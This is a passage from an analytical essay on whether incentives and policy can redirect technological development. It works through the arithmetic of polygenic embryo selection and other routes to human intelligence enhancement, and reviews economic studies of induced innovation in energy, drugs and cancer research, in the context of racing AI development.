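Even if a market errs, a planner might do no better. The usual objection to steering is that nobody knows enough to do it. Brynjolfsson himself observes that no brain can hold even a small fraction of the knowledge needed to run a medium-sized business. He uses this to explain why power used to be dispersed, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ministry could pick the right kind of AI for a whole economy.

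The difficulty is worse in Arthur's model, because a government has most influence early, when the technologies are nearly level and people know least about how good each could become. Arthur acknowledged in 1983 that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine, giving the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example, and warned that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs. He also doubted that patents could solve the problem, because latecomers can easily get around a narrow patent, and a patent on a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, keeps others from exploring it.

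The reply is a strong argument against detailed plans but a weaker one against some other kinds of steering. To tax a harmful side effect, a government has to estimate the harm, but it can leave firms to find the remedy. This works well for carbon emissions, which are easy to measure. It works less well for automation, because a tax inspector cannot easily tell whether a program has replaced a worker or assisted one. Governments could also keep several routes open until more is known, and would then only need to judge which ones are worth preserving.

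To improve on the market, a planner only has to be right more often than it is. An official who picks the better technology 60% of the time helps if lock-in is close to a coin toss, but does damage if the market already gets it right 70% of the time. Lobbying makes her record worse, and she may have motives of her own. With dangerous technologies, she sometimes needs to know less. In Bostrom's example of the vaccine and the engineered virus, she can see that the vaccine should come first without knowing what either will earn.

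### How far models can settle the question

Models are good at showing that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. In the 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a temporary subsidy permanently redirects research even though everyone pursues profit, so the profit motive alone does not prevent policy from having a lasting effect. Arthur's model shows that the technology that prevails need not be the best. These results count against the idea that payoffs make the order of development logically inevitable. They don't establish whether any government has the will and money to intervene, or would do so at the right time.

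Where the models do give definite answers, those answers can depend heavily on the exact parameter values. With α at 1/3, raising the elasticity of substitution from 1.4 to 1.6 turns a problem that needs permanent regulation into one that a temporary subsidy can solve. Lowering the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2.9 makes mutual pausing stable. Nobody can measure the payoffs of a race to superintelligence that precisely, and political leaders act on what they believe the payoffs are. Economists can at least measure how inventors respond to prices and subsidies, so the models of directed technical change are easier to check than the race games.

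The choice of players also determines part of a game model's result in advance. A game between two states leaves out courts, regulators, medical boards and voters, so we cannot use it to judge how much they matter. It gives each country a single set of preferences, although the companies that earn the interim revenue and the public that bears the risk may want different things.

Finally, in most of these models, people can work on either technology whenever they like. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, scientists can always move to the other sector and improve its machines by the same percentage. If Yudkowsky is right about prerequisites, some routes have to wait for other inventions, and no subsidy can buy a brain scan that depends on instruments nobody has invented. How much payoffs or policy can change the order therefore depends on the engineering.

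## Engineering evidence on which route to greater intelligence comes first

One engineering difference between the routes is how long it takes to try something and learn whether it worked. In twenty years, a researcher whose trials take a month can run 240 of them and learn from each, while a researcher who has to wait for a baby to grow up can run only one.

Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, at 15 points.

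### Drugs and other changes to the adult brain

Drugs have the shortest trials of any biological route, since a volunteer can take a pill in the morning and be tested that afternoon. A pill that clearly made people smarter would also find buyers at once. But the prospect of quick sales has not put drugs far ahead, because nobody has found one with a large effect. A reader who commented on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) knew of no drug that gives a significant enhancement beyond alertness.

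Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, so he favors one of the routes. His overview offers "Algernon's law" as a reason for the poor record of simple methods. If evolution could have made some change to the brain and did not, the change probably does nothing for reproduction or harms it. So if intelligence helps people reproduce, a change that raises intelligence must either have some other drawback or be one that evolution could not have made. This is a reason to doubt that a pill could raise intelligence greatly, but it is far from proof. Evolution is slow, and a drawback that mattered to our ancestors, such as a need for more food, may hardly matter now.

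A more ambitious idea is to look for signaling molecules that switch on whole networks of genes, as hormones do, and perhaps restore a childlike capacity to learn. Benson-Tilsen says he has not looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense. Another commenter thought researchers had neglected ultrasound, which can stimulate the brain from outside the skull. Neither approach has yet been shown to increase intelligence by a large amount.

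Doctors might also edit genes in an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for this is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The editing tools are hard to deliver, damage some DNA and miss many cells, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Embryo selection does not change DNA. In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each so the parents can choose which to implant. For a couple already having IVF, the extra cost is small. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern put it at about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo in 2016.

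The choice of embryo depends on a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic effects. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and measure how strongly each common variant is associated with higher results. To score an embryo, the laboratory counts its copies of each variant (0, 1 or 2), multiplies each count by the strength of the association, and adds up the products. The usual measure of a score's accuracy is *r*², the share of the variation in people's test results that the score explains.

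The embryos of one couple vary around the average of the two parents' scores, as *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank* confirmed in IVF families. Their scores have only half the variance found in the general population. The expected gain in IQ from implanting the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one is therefore

*G* = 15 × *r* × (1/√2) × *m*,

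where *m* is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies this formula to a score from 2019 that explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ, and to one from 2026 that is supposed to explain 19%.

| Embryos | *m* | Gain with the 2019 score | Gain with the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
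| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 15.0 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos because a new embryo helps only if it beats all the others. The tenth has a one in ten chance of doing so and the hundredth a one in a hundred chance, and its margin over the previous best also tends to shrink. Better scores help more, since the gain is proportional to *r*, the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that explains four times as much of the variance doubles the gain.

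The 2019 score comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), in which Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested the theory on simulated embryos. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men and generated offspring by the normal rules of inheritance. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, the top-scoring embryo was about 2.5 IQ points above the average. With ten, it was about 3 points above.

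In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics announced that its new score could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the company's white paper, that figure is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten, 14.3 points. With five embryos, the gap is 10.8 points. Parents who skip the test will, on average, implant an embryo with an average score, so the expected gain from testing is half the gap. The white paper gives this gain as about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

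These gains match what the formula gives for a score that explains 19% of the variance, so the company's arithmetic is correct, but whether the score explains that much is still an open question. The gains are about double the 2019 estimates because the square root of 19/4.3 is 2.1.

Part of the improvement comes from a change in what the percentage measures. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings who had taken a short reasoning test, then adjusted for the test's unreliability. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, meaning 40% of the variation in results is noise, the score explains about 11% of the variation in unadjusted results, and the gains are 4.2 and 5.5 test points. The adjustment is reasonable, since parents presumably care about ability rather than luck on test day. But Karavani and colleagues made no such adjustment, so a direct comparison exaggerates the progress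 since 2019.

Independent estimates of the ceiling vary. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses 14%, from a large study of siblings, as the most that common variants could explain within families, and gets a gain of 6 points from ten embryos. Nucleus's 19% is above that 14% limit. If the 14% refers to equally noisy test results, however, the same correction raises it to about 23%, which is above Nucleus's figure. Gwern estimated that common variants explain a third of the differences in intelligence, which gave a ceiling of 9 points from ten embryos. A gain of 7 points is therefore plausible but close to the most this method can deliver from ten embryos.

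Scores based on unrelated people can mislead because they pick up family circumstances as well as biology. A variant may be linked to high test results only because it is common in well-off families. For this reason, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses the need to test scores on siblings, who share parents and ancestry. Nucleus did this, but geneticists still do not fully understand what the scores measure. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes an analysis of British data in which variants' direct effects on a person's IQ were negatively correlated with the effects associated with the family, at about −0.59. There is no agreed explanation for this result.

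### What one couple can expect

A couple can't predict much about their own child from an average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5 and a score explains 19% of the variance, picking the sibling with the higher score identifies the smarter one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Karavani and colleagues considered a favorable case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15% of the variance. The child's expected IQ was about 106, but the 95% range ran from 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 was about one in four.

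The researchers also looked at 28 large families with grown children, using height because its genetic scores are much more accurate. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

Several practical matters shrink the gain further. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, points out that many healthy-looking embryos never become children. If a couple with five embryos implants them in order of score, and each has an even chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain is about 3.0 points rather than 5.4, because the couple often has to use the second or third choice. Parents may also want to select for health, and giving equal weight to two unrelated scores cuts the gain in each by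 a factor of √2. The scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. A genetic tendency toward higher IQ is also associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism.

Disease screening supplies most of the interim payoff, though its value depends on the disease. In one simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, choosing among ten embryos lowers body mass index by about one point. If "obese" means an index above 40, the risk of obesity falls by about 45%, but many of the people no longer classed as obese only go from 41 to 40 and are hardly any healthier. A similar reduction in cancer risk could be a real benefit, because a person either has cancer or does not. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026) found modest differences in breast cancer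 scores among real embryos, but could not determine whether they would affect anyone's health.

An embryo selected for intelligence would take over twenty years to become an adult researcher. But geneticists can improve the genetic score used for selection through short trials, because they can test it on siblings who have already grown up.

### Repeated selection and editing

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a way around the slow growth of the gain from selection. A laboratory would select the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with others to make new embryos, and select again. Each round would take months instead of a human generation. Assuming much better genetic scores than today's, they estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos once, and up to 65 points after five rounds.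 With the 2026 score, five rounds would give roughly 36 points at best, and less once the embryos become genetically alike.

Benson-Tilsen's preferred version would select chromosomes in dividing cells. If researchers learn to trigger the right kind of cell division in the laboratory, he estimates that this could raise a polygenic score by more than 10 SDs in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. With a score that explains one-ninth of the variance in IQ (*r*² = 1/9), 10 SDs of selection would raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points.

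Neither method works in humans yet. Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm need the right marks for an embryo to develop normally, and biologists do not fully know how to produce them in cultured cells.

The 50-point figure is also an extrapolation. Geneticists estimate the effects of variants in people who have an ordinary mixture of them, and nobody knows whether those effects still add up in a person with far more favorable variants than anyone has ever had. A critic who replied to Benson-Tilsen argued that side effects could take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen expects big risks from pushing any score too far, so he would stop at a few standard deviations.

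Germline editing changes DNA that a child can pass on to later generations. A Chinese scientist has already edited a single gene in embryos to try to make babies resistant to HIV. Raising intelligence would require many more edits, because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each successful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 20 points would take a hundred edits in one cell, without serious damage elsewhere. Anomaly, of the embryo-selection company Herasight, told SynBioBeta in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight benefits if people believe this, but start-ups that hope to edit embryos have not yet shown otherwise. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes several of these start-ups, one of which closed in March 2026 after its founders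 fell out.

### Implants and emulations

Present brain-computer interfaces make fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that they would need more than a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. He expects each tenfold increase to take several years. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter the brain.

A harder problem is what to connect the brain to. Nobody knows how to write a program that transforms neural signals in a way that helps a person think. Benson-Tilsen therefore sees more promise in linking brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can already make use of one another. Linking two people might take a hundred times fewer connections, but it would not turn them into one person with two brains.

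Implants can help people who are paralyzed, and that market funds better electrodes. For healthy people, the obvious uses are quick access to facts and calculations, which cheaper products already provide. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers proposed an AI that hears what its user hears and gives advice through earbuds. This is tool augmentation, and it would compete with implants for the easiest part of their market without requiring surgery.

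For whole brain emulation, neuroscientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in less than a second but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, which Benson-Tilsen considers necessary for the kind of thinking that matters. A full test of an emulation would be extremely expensive, and it is hard to tell whether a part works before the whole does. One reader cited a prediction market that put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48%. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because bettors prefer questions that pay out soon.

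### Whether upgrading takes more knowledge than building

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that anyone who knew enough to upgrade a scanned brain would already have known enough to build an AI. This argument remains convincing for emulations, and Benson-Tilsen also warns that partial success at emulating a brain could be a major advance in AI.

But the argument does not carry over to genetics. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes methods that require people to figure out for themselves what makes a brain smart from methods that copy nature's work. Polygenic scores belong to the second group. Geneticists can calculate one without knowing what most of its variants do in a neuron, and having it brings no one closer to programming a mind. Researchers could therefore, in principle, use genetics to make people smarter without first learning how to build an AI.

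AI developers turned out not to need the knowledge either. They trained large networks on human writing and then on tasks with checkable answers, without detailed brain scans or a finished theory of thought, and they still understand little of what goes on inside those networks. So the order Yudkowsky predicted has held up so far, but for a reason only partly like his. AI and embryo selection both advanced by applying statistics to large amounts of data, but they differed mainly in how soon they could deliver. AI developers can test a change within days and sell a better model within months, whereas an embryo company can improve its score quickly but cannot deliver a smarter adult for two decades.

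Short trials and early sales both favor AI, so its lead does not show which of the two matters more. Drugs are a better test because they would also offer quick trials and eager buyers. They have achieved little, which suggests that payoffs cannot advance a route when nobody knows how to make it work. Among the genetic and adult methods, payoffs do seem to matter. Benson-Tilsen expects genetic selection to beat adult methods partly because almost the same techniques lower disease risks and treat infertility, which gives scientists, parents and investors reasons to improve them besides raising intelligence.

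### Enhancement together with a halt to AI

In 2008, Yudkowsky would not rely on enhanced humans arriving before AI. He now wants people to hold AI back so that enhanced humans can arrive first. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* reports that Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification (HIA) as perhaps the main way out of the danger from AI, once people have delayed AI for a while. The website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares invites biologists, investors and policymakers to help.

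In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think researchers can probably work out how to align a superintelligence in principle, but that today's researchers could not do it on the first critical try. People "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might. They also call humans "pre-aligned" because people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. In their view, even if the smarter researchers failed, they might design better treaties and institutions, and faster progress in medicine would weaken the case for rushing to build AI.

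Benson-Tilsen grants the objection that some enhanced people would work on more powerful AI, but argues that smarter people would also see the danger more easily, and that a society with more able people is better at restraining a reckless few. This argument depends on wide access to enhancement. If only a small group could buy it, that group might escape control, as Vinge feared. Another objection is that people could become much more intelligent without staying kind, since nobody has tested whether human values survive such a change. This danger seems smaller for a genetically selected child than for an emulation, whose makers would have to reconstruct the parts of the brain that underlie its values.

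The plan needs a long halt to AI development. Suppose that AI able to outdo every researcher would otherwise arrive in 10 years, that strong genetic methods need 10 years of research, and that enhanced children begin useful work at 25. They would start work in year 35, which is 25 years too late. Finishing the genetic research immediately would close 10 years of the gap. The other 15 would have to come from delaying AI, because more funding can't make children grow up faster.

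### The timing objection and Benson-Tilsen's replies

Even sympathetic readers may think genetic enhancement is a waste of effort because AI will overtake it. Benson-Tilsen responds to this objection in a 2026 *FAQ* on "reprogenetics", his word for genetic selection and editing in reproduction. He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, which is a much higher bar than today's models meet.

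He first replies that enhancement is neglected, so one more person does more good as the third to work on speeding it up than as the three-thousandth to work on AI safety. This is a fair point about where the next volunteer should work, but it doesn't change how long children take to grow up. A field may also have few workers because others have correctly judged that its results will come late.

Benson-Tilsen also denies that anyone should be confident of AGI within 15 years. In his view, AI systems have mostly copied skills that humans worked out first, need far more examples than a person does, and are worse at coming up with good new concepts. He adds that coding is not what holds back the most important research, so AI that writes code will not speed it up much. This reply has become weaker because the strongest models of late 2026 produce mathematical results without a human solution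 to copy. A commenter on the *FAQ* also observed that training on tasks can give a model skills that the task writers lack. The commenter expected the models of 2031 to learn to write such tasks themselves, but thought the process might stay slow for years.

Another reply is that a credible plan for smarter humans would reduce the motive to build AGI, since people could hope for cures and abundance without the risk. Benson-Tilsen presumes the effect is not very large. The effect would also require a great deal of trust in the plan, because the AI companies' customers want results this year.

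His most careful reply uses probabilities. Suppose that AGI has a fixed chance *h* of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that enhanced humans would make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. The benefit of those ten years is the chance that AGI would have come between the two dates:

(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

If *h* is 5%, which puts the median arrival less than 14 years away, this is about 5 percentage points. If *h* is 10%, it is still about 1 point, which would be a lot if the alternative is extinction. But the result falls steeply as AGI becomes more likely, to about a hundredth of a percentage point at 20% a year. The formula also assumes that enhanced humans will succeed. If they have a one in five chance, the 5 points become 1. So the argument works for someone who thinks that AGI may well take decades or that a halt is likely, but not for someone who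 is nearly sure that AGI will come soon and that no one will stop it.

Benson-Tilsen compares a pause in AI development to bailing out a leaking boat, which gains time but is useless unless somebody also patches the hull. If human enhancement is the patch, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

The remaining proposal is to enhance adults, who would not need twenty years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be better if it worked, and says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects it to take decades. Natural genetic variation already provides billions of experiments, but there is no comparable record of changes to adult brains. Each trial could take months or years and would add one data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes people smarter. Adult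 brains are also much less flexible than children's, and they are hard to reach through the skull and the barrier that keeps most drugs out.

A commenter on the earlier overview suggested starting small, by raising average intelligence by 2 SDs and relying on the smarter people to find the next improvement. Another participant replied that even an adult who became smarter overnight might take ten years to master a new field. At that pace, humans would complete a few rounds of self-improvement in the time an AI company takes to train dozens of models.

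### AI as a means to augmentation

AI might deliver human augmentation. One commenter was surprised that Benson-Tilsen's overview did not include handing the problem to a sufficiently advanced AI, which could speed up some of the known methods or find new ones. AI would then come first and augmentation second, and neither would have to be abandoned.

How much time AI could save depends on the route. It could help most where progress is limited by ideas, design or data analysis, such as building better genetic scores from existing DNA records, finding ways to correct the epigenome, designing molecules that reach the brain, or interpreting scans for an emulation. It could do much less to shorten waits for results. Observing a drug's effects over ten years takes ten years, unless models of the body become good enough to replace the observation. Selected babies would still take as long to grow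 up, so help from AI should favor drugs, implants and emulations over selecting babies, and could reverse Benson-Tilsen's ranking.

People would also need a reason to pay for enhancement. If machines already do the hardest thinking, an employer gains little from a smarter employee. Demand would come instead from people who want to be more capable for their own sake or their children's. Some might want it badly, perhaps to keep up with decisions they would otherwise have to leave to machines. But the buyers, the price and the purpose would all differ from those in a world where enhanced humans came first.

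AI could help produce enhanced researchers in time to make AI safe only if it is good enough at biology for some years before it becomes dangerous. The commenter who expected slow self-improvement thought this period could last many years. If it lasted ten, an adult treatment might be ready before the end, but a child conceived at the start would be nine, too young to do research.

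## Statistical studies of what redirects invention

When inventors have several technically promising ideas to choose from, economists can measure how much of the work shifts between them as payoffs change. They count patents, clinical trials or newly approved products, and usually report an elasticity, the percentage by which invention rises when a price or the size of a market rises by 1%.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in data on sales and inventions. The economist Jacob Schmookler showed in 1966 that the two are correlated, and argued that sales mostly come first. But Acemoglu and Linn (2004) point out in *Market Size in Innovation* that better products also win larger markets. A convincing study therefore needs a payoff that changed for reasons unrelated to inventors, such as an oil crisis, a baby boom or a treaty.

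### Fuel prices and the direction of engineering

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, when oil prices rose steeply twice and then fell. Inventors patented more ways to save energy when it cost more. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, gives Popp's elasticities as 0.06 in the short run and 0.35 in the long run. This means that if energy prices double, energy patents rise by about 4% at first and 28% eventually.

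Popp also estimated how useful each field's existing knowledge was, based on how often later patents cited earlier ones. Inventors produced more where they had better knowledge to build on. Prerequisites and payoffs therefore both affected invention in the same data.

A national energy price affects all American inventors at once, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other nationwide changes in the same years, such as government energy programs. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, addressed this problem by calculating a separate fuel price for each company in the car industry. These prices differ because the companies sell in different mixes of countries, and fuel taxes vary a great deal between countries. Hémous (2024), one of the co-authors, describes the method in the lecture *Green Innovation*.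 The researchers counted each company's patents from 1978 to 2005, classed electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and fossil-fuel engines as dirty, and related the counts to the fuel price the company had faced two years earlier and to its previous patents.

Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. The elasticity for clean patents was between 0.84 and 0.97, so a 10% higher fuel price was associated with 8% to 10% more clean patents.

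Companies also tended to keep inventing the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had invented before, and they were influenced by what others around them had been inventing. This is the head start from the 2012 model of clean and dirty inputs, observed in real firms. Aghion and colleagues also simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

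The study's method leaves room for doubt, because a country with high fuel taxes may also subsidize clean research or have greener customers, and a carmaker that sells there would respond to all of these. The data also end in 2005, before electric cars sold in large numbers. In many countries, much of the price of fuel is tax, so legislatures partly set the payoff in this study.

Energy prices can also change which features of a product engineers improve. Acemoglu and Linn describe a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. During the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, it became much more efficient while its cost hardly changed.

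### Market size and new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn's study used the aging of the American baby boomers, who were mostly under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the following two decades. As the boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take, a shift no drug company could have caused. The economists sorted drugs into 33 categories, worked out how much each age group spends on each, and held those spending habits fixed, so their measure of market size changed only when the number or income of people of each age changed.

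Between 1970 and 2000, a drug category whose potential market grew by 1% got about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The effect was 4% to 6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. These effects look too large, because companies would be responding far more than proportionally to market growth. But actual sales may have grown by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market, which would make invention roughly proportional to actual sales.

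Drugs with new ingredients responded to both the market at the time of approval and the market five years later. Since research takes 10 to 15 years to lead to an approved drug, companies must have been responding to demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Firms can evidently plan for a distant payoff when they can forecast it, and the number of 50-year-olds in ten years' time is easy to forecast.

Later estimates are lower. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues measured a disease's market by what patients, insurers and governments would spend on treatment during the life of a patent, and found an elasticity of about 0.25. That is about a quarter of the earlier study's elasticity for actual sales, roughly 1, which is the fair comparison.

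| Study | What changes | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to double invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popp, long run | Energy price | 28% more energy patents | 7 times |
| Aghion and colleagues | Fuel price | 79–96% more clean car patents | 2.0–2.3 times |
| Acemoglu and Linn | Actual drug sales | About 100% more new drugs | 2 times |
| Dubois and colleagues | Expected drug spending | 19% more new drugs | 16 times |

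The table is only a rough guide, because it applies each elasticity to changes much larger than most of those the researchers observed. The studies all find that invention increases where there is more money to be made, but their estimates differ so much that a government wanting to double the flow of new drugs for a disease might have to double the market or multiply it by sixteen.

Basic science may respond less to market size than product development does. In 2006 Medicare Part D began to offer older people in the United States insurance for prescription drugs, which enlarged the market for the drugs they use. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade. If this is right, a larger market leads to more products that scientists already know how to develop, but does less to produce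 the discoveries that later products will need. This matters for biological augmentation, where the main obstacles, such as the chemical marks on the DNA of eggs and sperm, are still problems of basic biology.

### Delay and cancer research

If interim payoffs direct research, companies should neglect projects that take a long time to earn anything, even valuable ones. This is difficult to test because nobody keeps a record of the projects that companies never started. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, got around this problem by studying cancer drugs. To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. The trial can be short if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but takes far longer if most survive for a decade. Patients' survival time therefore predicts how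 long a company would have to wait before selling a drug, even one that nobody has tried to develop.

Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. A biotechnology company funded a 3-year trial in men whose cancer had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in men whose cancer had not.

Budish and colleagues matched American cancer patient records with a registry of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011, and divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Metastatic cancers, which have spread to distant parts of the body, had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and nearly 12,000 trials, while localized cancers had a survival rate of about 70% and about 6,000 trials. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and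 differences in the number of patients did not explain this.

Early cancers may get less research because they are scientifically harder to improve on, or because patients with little time left are willing to pay more. To test these explanations, the researchers looked at leukemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system. For these cancers, regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures as stand-ins for survival, called surrogate endpoints, so companies need not wait to see who survives. At a given survival rate, these cancers had about 112% more trials than others, and long survival no longer discouraged research. Where patients die soon and a surrogate saves little time, these cancers had about as many trials as the rest, which makes it less likely that they are simply easier to study.

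The researchers estimated from this comparison that one more year of delay reduces research by 7% to 23%. If the effect compounds, a ten-year delay would reduce research by 52% to 93%.

Some of this reluctance is sensible, since patients also benefit from getting a drug sooner, so the question is whether companies are too impatient. Publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% for each 10-point increase in the survival rate, and privately funded ones fell by a further 4.4%. Among trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder, nearly all had public funding. The registry names the funder for only about half of trials, but this would distort the comparison only if the missing data were related to survival.

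One reason for the extra impatience is patent law. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply before trials begin, so a long trial uses up their protection. Suppose that a drug stays useful forever and that everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. The protected years then make up this share of the drug's discounted useful life:

1 − (1/1.05)^(20 − *t*),

where *t* is the length of the trial in years. The share is 56% after a 3-year trial and only 9% after an 18-year trial. If the company discounts at 10% while society still discounts at 5%, the shares fall to 37% and 4%. The study could not determine whether patent law or corporate impatience matters more. But if the 20 years started when the drug went on sale, delay would reduce a patient company's incentive only in proportion to the drug's value to society. Part of the preference for quick payoffs therefore comes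 from a rule that a legislature could change.

The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because of these delays. They also found that all six drugs American regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly financed trials.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) reports contrary evidence. In its data, companies mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have high survival rates even at stage III. But these cancers are also very common, so their large markets make up for the wait. Budish and colleagues accounted for market size and also compared different stages of the same cancer, so both sets of findings can be right.

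The lesson for human enhancement is that companies are discouraged by a long wait to get paid. An embryo-testing company can charge parents as soon as it has a genetic score, which works like a surrogate endpoint, but somebody who wants more capable researchers gets nothing until the children grow up. Payoffs may therefore lead companies to sell scores to parents long before anyone has a reason to pay for a generation of enhanced scientists. A company developing a drug for healthy adults can't get paid that early if regulators require years of safety data.

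### Governments as customers and price setters

The largest deliberate redirection of American research came in the Second World War, when the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicine and other wartime needs. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions that came out of these contracts. They found that places that had received more of the work were still producing more patents decades later, and that American invention as a whole had shifted lastingly toward the technologies the Office had funded. The contracts went largely to places with existing expertise, and Cold War budgets later supported many of the same fields, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the wartime money alone. Still, the government redirected research without any other country's agreement, mainly by paying for the work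 it wanted.

Since 2005, the European Union has put a price on carbon dioxide by requiring large industrial sites to hold a permit for each ton they emit. Smaller sites are exempt, and a 2016 study by Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre used this threshold to compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. The regulated companies produced up to 10% more low-carbon patents and did not cut back on other inventions. But they accounted for so few of Europe's low-carbon patents that the total rose by only about 1%. Permits were also cheap for much of the period, so a higher price might have had a larger effect.

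Solar power shows how subsidies can lower costs. Governments, notably those of Japan and Germany, paid people to install panels when solar electricity was still far too expensive to compete. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik broke down the fall in the cost of panels from 1980 to 2012 into its causes. Public and private research contributed most, and after 2001 economies of scale were nearly as important. They concluded that policies that enlarged the market were essential to both private research and scale. Their method cannot show what would have happened without subsidies, but the history resembles the model in which a few countries make a clean technology good enough that others want it without a treaty.

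Governments can also create a market for a medicine. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Amy Finkelstein of three American policies that made vaccines more profitable: a recommendation that all infants get the hepatitis B vaccine, Medicare coverage of flu shots, and a fund that protected some manufacturers from lawsuits. Companies responded by running more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases these policies covered. A law that rewards developing drugs for rare diseases seems to have worked too, since another study found that deaths from those diseases fell relative to deaths from other diseases.

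*Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of plans to promise companies a market for new vaccines, interprets Finkelstein's results less favorably. It reports her estimate that a permanent extra dollar of yearly vaccine revenue brings only about six cents of extra research a year, and argues that the response came from large firms testing vaccines they had already discovered and shelved. This fits the evidence on Medicare Part D. Promising a market seems to work well for finishing known ideas but poorly for producing new ones.

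### A global agreement that redirected invention

The cases so far involved single countries or a bloc. The clearest case of nearly the whole world deliberately redirecting invention is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

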